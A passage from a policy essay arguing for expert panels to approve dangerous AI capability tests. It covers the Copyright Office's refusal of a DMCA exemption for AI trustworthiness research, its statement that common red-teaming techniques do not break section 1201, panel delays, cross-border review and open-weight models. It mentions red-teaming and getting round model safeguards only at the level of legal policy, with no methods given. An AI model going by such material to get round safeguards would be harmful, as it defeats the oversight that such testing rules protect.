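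The case for a ban is that experts may be unable to estimate the chance of a disaster, which could make a panel's approval little better than a guess. A ban is also easy to understand and treats everyone alike. But it would leave defenders ignorant of what released models can do, while criminals would go on experimenting. A ban therefore makes sense for a dangerous test that would reveal little more than a safer one, such as letting a model control laboratory equipment that could make a pandemic virus, since a computer simulation would answer most of the same questions.

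### The copyright exemption that AI researchers didn't get

In copyright law, the US government has considered a class exemption for AI testing and refused it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits people from breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt groups of users for the next three years, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

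Such exemptions can carry conditions. According to Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), university researchers may break digital locks to build collections of texts for computer analysis if they obtained the copies legally and keep them secure. Nobody reviews the researchers' projects individually in advance.

In the round that ended in October 2024, the Office sorted 11 petitions for new or wider exemptions into seven classes, and the Register recommended granting three of the classes in whole or in part, according to the law firm Finnegan. She rejected one that would have covered research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. Its supporters included academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on the law around security research.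 They wanted it to cover good-faith research on more than security and safety, according to the council's memorandum of their meeting with the Office, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024). Opponents called the proposal too broad and the evidence for it sparse, according to IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*.

The Office decided that the exemption would not solve the researchers' problems. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes Suzanne Wilson, the Office's general counsel, as saying that petitioners have to show that the ban on breaking locks is what harms them. She said the refusal was not a judgement on whether the research was a good idea. Much of what the researchers feared came from the AI companies, which can close the account of anyone who tries to get round a model's safeguards, and an exemption from copyright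 law would not restore those accounts.

The refusal still helped researchers, because the Copyright Office stated that common techniques for testing AI models do not in themselves break section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes this reasoning in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Researchers can learn more about what is legal by reading the ruling, without having to apply for anything.

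The next round is under way, but it is unclear whether it has reopened the question of AI testing. On 28 October 2026 the Office sorted the new petitions and one disputed renewal into ten classes (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Its page names only the class on repairing devices. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, mentions six of the ten, none of which concerns AI testing. Supporters of the new exemptions have until 7 December to submit their evidence, and the last comments are due on 22 March 2027. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the separate exemption for good-faith security research should continue.

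If AI research is among the ten classes, an exemption could begin in October 2027. If it isn't, the next opportunity is normally October 2030, six years after the refusal. A panel that took six years to reconsider a case would be too slow for AI. Class exemptions, such as those in copyright law, also only remove a legal obstacle for people who already have the thing they want to study, whereas AI evaluators usually need a company to give them the model. A panel with a legal right to examine models could deal with both the legal obstacle and the lack of access in one decision.

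### Are panels too slow?

If an outside evaluator gets a model only a few weeks before its release and the panel takes 31 days, the evaluator may have to choose between skipping the test and running it illegally, and the developer may release the model untested. This delay would be a decisive objection to the panel if every application had to start from scratch.

But most of the 31 days concern the test network, which an evaluator can build before the model exists. The evaluator could apply with the previous model's scores, get the network approved, and wait about ten days when the new model arrives. A developer that plans to release a model in June could apply in March. An emergency, such as an attack already under way, requires a power to approve tests faster, with a review afterwards.

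A panel would still be slow when demand jumped, because a queue grows very quickly once a panel is near capacity. Whether this objection proved right would depend largely on the panel's budget.

### Do panels legitimise dangerous work?

A company whose test goes wrong could point to the panel's approval and claim that it had done everything required of it. Panel members might also come to see refusing as a failure to help, especially since experts on dangerous tests usually believe that some of them are worthwhile. The supposedly temporary retention of the smallpox virus, which has lasted more than 25 years, supports this worry.

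People who think AI development should stop have a more basic objection. Testing helps companies build and sell more capable models, so a panel that makes tests safer could make the whole enterprise look more responsible than it is. A panel can't answer this objection because its job is only to judge tests. Legislators would have to decide separately whether anyone should build the models, and a working panel might make that decision seem less urgent to them.

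But refusing to set up a panel doesn't stop the tests. In 2026 companies ran them without outside approval, and they were legal or at least went unpunished at the time. The law could also state that a panel's approval is no defence if outsiders sue over damage, so that the company still pays for a mistake the panel missed. The British defence for testing image generators does protect testers from prosecution, but there the test itself would otherwise be a crime. For hacking tests, a similar defence should cover only attacks on the approved network.

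The hypothetical panel also helps by asking what the developer will do with the result. If the developer would do nothing with it, the panel can refuse, and the developer can't advertise a test that had no purpose.

### Other countries and open-weight models

A national panel binds only people and companies that its government can punish. A developer could move its dangerous tests to a country with no panel, much as drug companies used to shop around for ethics boards. Without a world regulator, governments have still reduced this problem for drugs. The FDA accepts the results of a foreign trial only if the trial met standards that include independent ethics review, so a company that wants to sell in America gains little from avoiding review abroad. A government could likewise require developers that sell models in its market to have their dangerous tests reviewed by a panel it accepts.

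Countries could then accept one another's approvals. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's chemical safety tests when laboratories follow agreed methods, so companies don't have to repeat them. A few governments with similar panels could start without waiting for the rest. A full treaty would take much longer. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, cites as a precedent the START agreement on nuclear weapons, which took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

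None of this reaches a developer that doesn't sell abroad or a government that wants dangerous capabilities for its own use. But the six 2026 accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all involved organisations that American or British law could bind. Testers elsewhere may have had accidents they never disclosed, so we can't tell what share of all accidents those laws could cover, but the six show that a panel in one or two countries would have plenty of work.

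Open-weight models are harder for the panel to oversee because anyone can download and run them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may work less well when users have its files, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and controls on one company's models may become obsolete when others train equally capable ones without safeguards. Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need the panel's permission to use it, and the panel might never learn of a test on private computers.

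A panel could still review the decision to publish the files of a highly capable model, since a developer can't take them back. It could also review the largest tests of models that are already public. Running 500 agents around the clock takes a lot of computing power, which most testers would rent, and the law could require cloud companies to ask these customers for a permission number. But cloud companies can't easily tell an attack test from ordinary programming, and the rule wouldn't cover small tests. Governments would have to handle those through ordinary criminal law and better defences for the systems that the models might attack.
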